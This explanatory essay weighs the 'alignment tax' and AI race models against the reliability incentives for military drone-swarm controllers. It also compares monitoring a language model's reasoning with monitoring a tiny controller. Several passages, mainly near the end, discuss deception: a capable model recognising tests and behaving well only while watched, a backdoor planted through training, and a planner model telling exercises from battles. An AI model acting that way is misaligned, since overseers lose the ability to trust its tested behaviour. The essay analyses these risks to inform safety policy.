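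Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. Their main fear was that rivals would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". He urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

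### The claim that whoever pays the tax loses

Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily move to a rival. The military version of this argument is that a side that limits itself to inspectable controllers will lose to a side that doesn't.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this worry as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

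Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

ε × se/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

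If the formula gives more than 1, s is 1 and there is no risk. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
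| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these cases, more teams and more enmity increase the danger. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are safest, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A larger μ reduces the risk because a team then gains little from cutting corners compared with what it gains from skill.

Several of the model's assumptions fit swarms poorly. The model has a single race with one winner, but armies field successive generations of drones and can learn from each. A disaster in the model is equally bad for everyone, whereas a faulty swarm mainly harms whoever is nearby. In the model, caution can also only lower a team's score, which is doubtful for a weapon that has to work in battle.

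The model also doesn't distinguish between competing companies and competing states. Leike's warning applies to markets without universal standards, but a defence ministry is often the main buyer and can require the same evidence from every bidder, so a careful company need not lose the contract. The Pentagon's present emphasis on speed works against this, but the Pentagon could change it. No buyer sets rules for two hostile states, so the race argument is stronger between states.

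The alignment tax matters much less when a system has no competitors. Leike suggests that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI that does alignment research, because such a system doesn't compete in a market. Similarly, a swarm that maps a minefield after a war can usually take the time to fly over the area twice.

### Whether armies will pay for reliability anyway

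One reply to the race argument is that armies have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, because unreliable ones lose wars and hit their own side. In a comment about the race model in LessWrong's *AI arms race*, a reader argues more generally that teams have an incentive to be safe in at least some respects because their systems must be effective in the real world.

A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a team that gives up safety loses a share k of the performance it would gain, because its drones crash or attack friendly vehicles. Cutting s by ε then raises its score by only (1 − k)ε, and the safety level becomes μ / (en(1 − k)). With μ = 1 and full enmity, raising k from 0 to 0.5 raises s from 0.5 to 1 for two teams and from 0.2 to 0.4 for five.

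For faults that regularly hurt an army's own forces, k is probably high, since troops notice and may stop using the weapon. Suppose an armed version of B would destroy its target on 90% of missions and A on 75%. If B's mistakes lead units to leave it on the ground for one mission in five, it succeeds on only 72% of all missions, so choosing A sacrifices no performance. Leike gives an example of a negative tax from language models, in which people preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights that was trained to follow instructions over one with 175 billion that was not.

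Self-interest can also favour the less reliable weapon. Suppose both controllers fly every mission, and B hits a friendly vehicle on 2% of missions and A on 0.1%. If a commander counts one friendly loss as cancelling one enemy loss, B scores 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 and A about 0.75. A scores higher only if the commander gives a friendly loss more than about eight times the weight of an enemy one. Many commanders would do so, but one who is losing might not.

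An army also has less reason to look for harm to civilians in enemy territory, and may never learn of it. Troops also won't complain about a weakness that the enemy hasn't found yet. The argument from self-interest rests more on reasoning than on measurement. It gives good reason to expect armies to fix common faults that hurt their own side, but not to expect them to choose readable controllers, because an army can also get reliability from testing or from a monitor like C's.

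### Where the parallel fails

Swarm controllers can be tiny. B has 5,955 weights, whereas OpenAI had trouble keeping its sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading language models are far larger. Verification tools can already prove some properties of networks of B's size. The difficulty of understanding Astra therefore doesn't show that nobody can check B, or that making B more readable would require as large a sacrifice.

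A swarm's failures are also easier to see than a language model's. A drone that leaves its permitted area shows up on a tracking screen, and two drones that collide fall to the ground, while a language model's wrong answer can look right to the person who asked for it. The parallel holds better for swarm failures that go unnoticed, such as a vehicle the swarm never reported or a strike on the wrong lorry.

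A main reason for monitoring a language model's reasoning is that a capable model might have hidden aims, recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. B has no memory, and none of its 24 inputs tells it whether a flight is a test. The same inputs always produce the same command, so B can't behave differently just because it is being tested. It can still pass every test and then fail on a mission that produces inputs the tests didn't cover. Someone with access to its training could also plant a harmful response to a rare input. Testers have to search for both problems, but they don't have to assume that B is deceiving them.

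That would change if a swarm used a large language model to interpret orders or plan missions. A planner that reads messages and remembers earlier ones might be able to tell an exercise from a battle, and its chain of thought might be as hard to monitor as Astra's. Readable flight rules could still keep the drones apart, but they wouldn't show why the planner sent them to a particular place.
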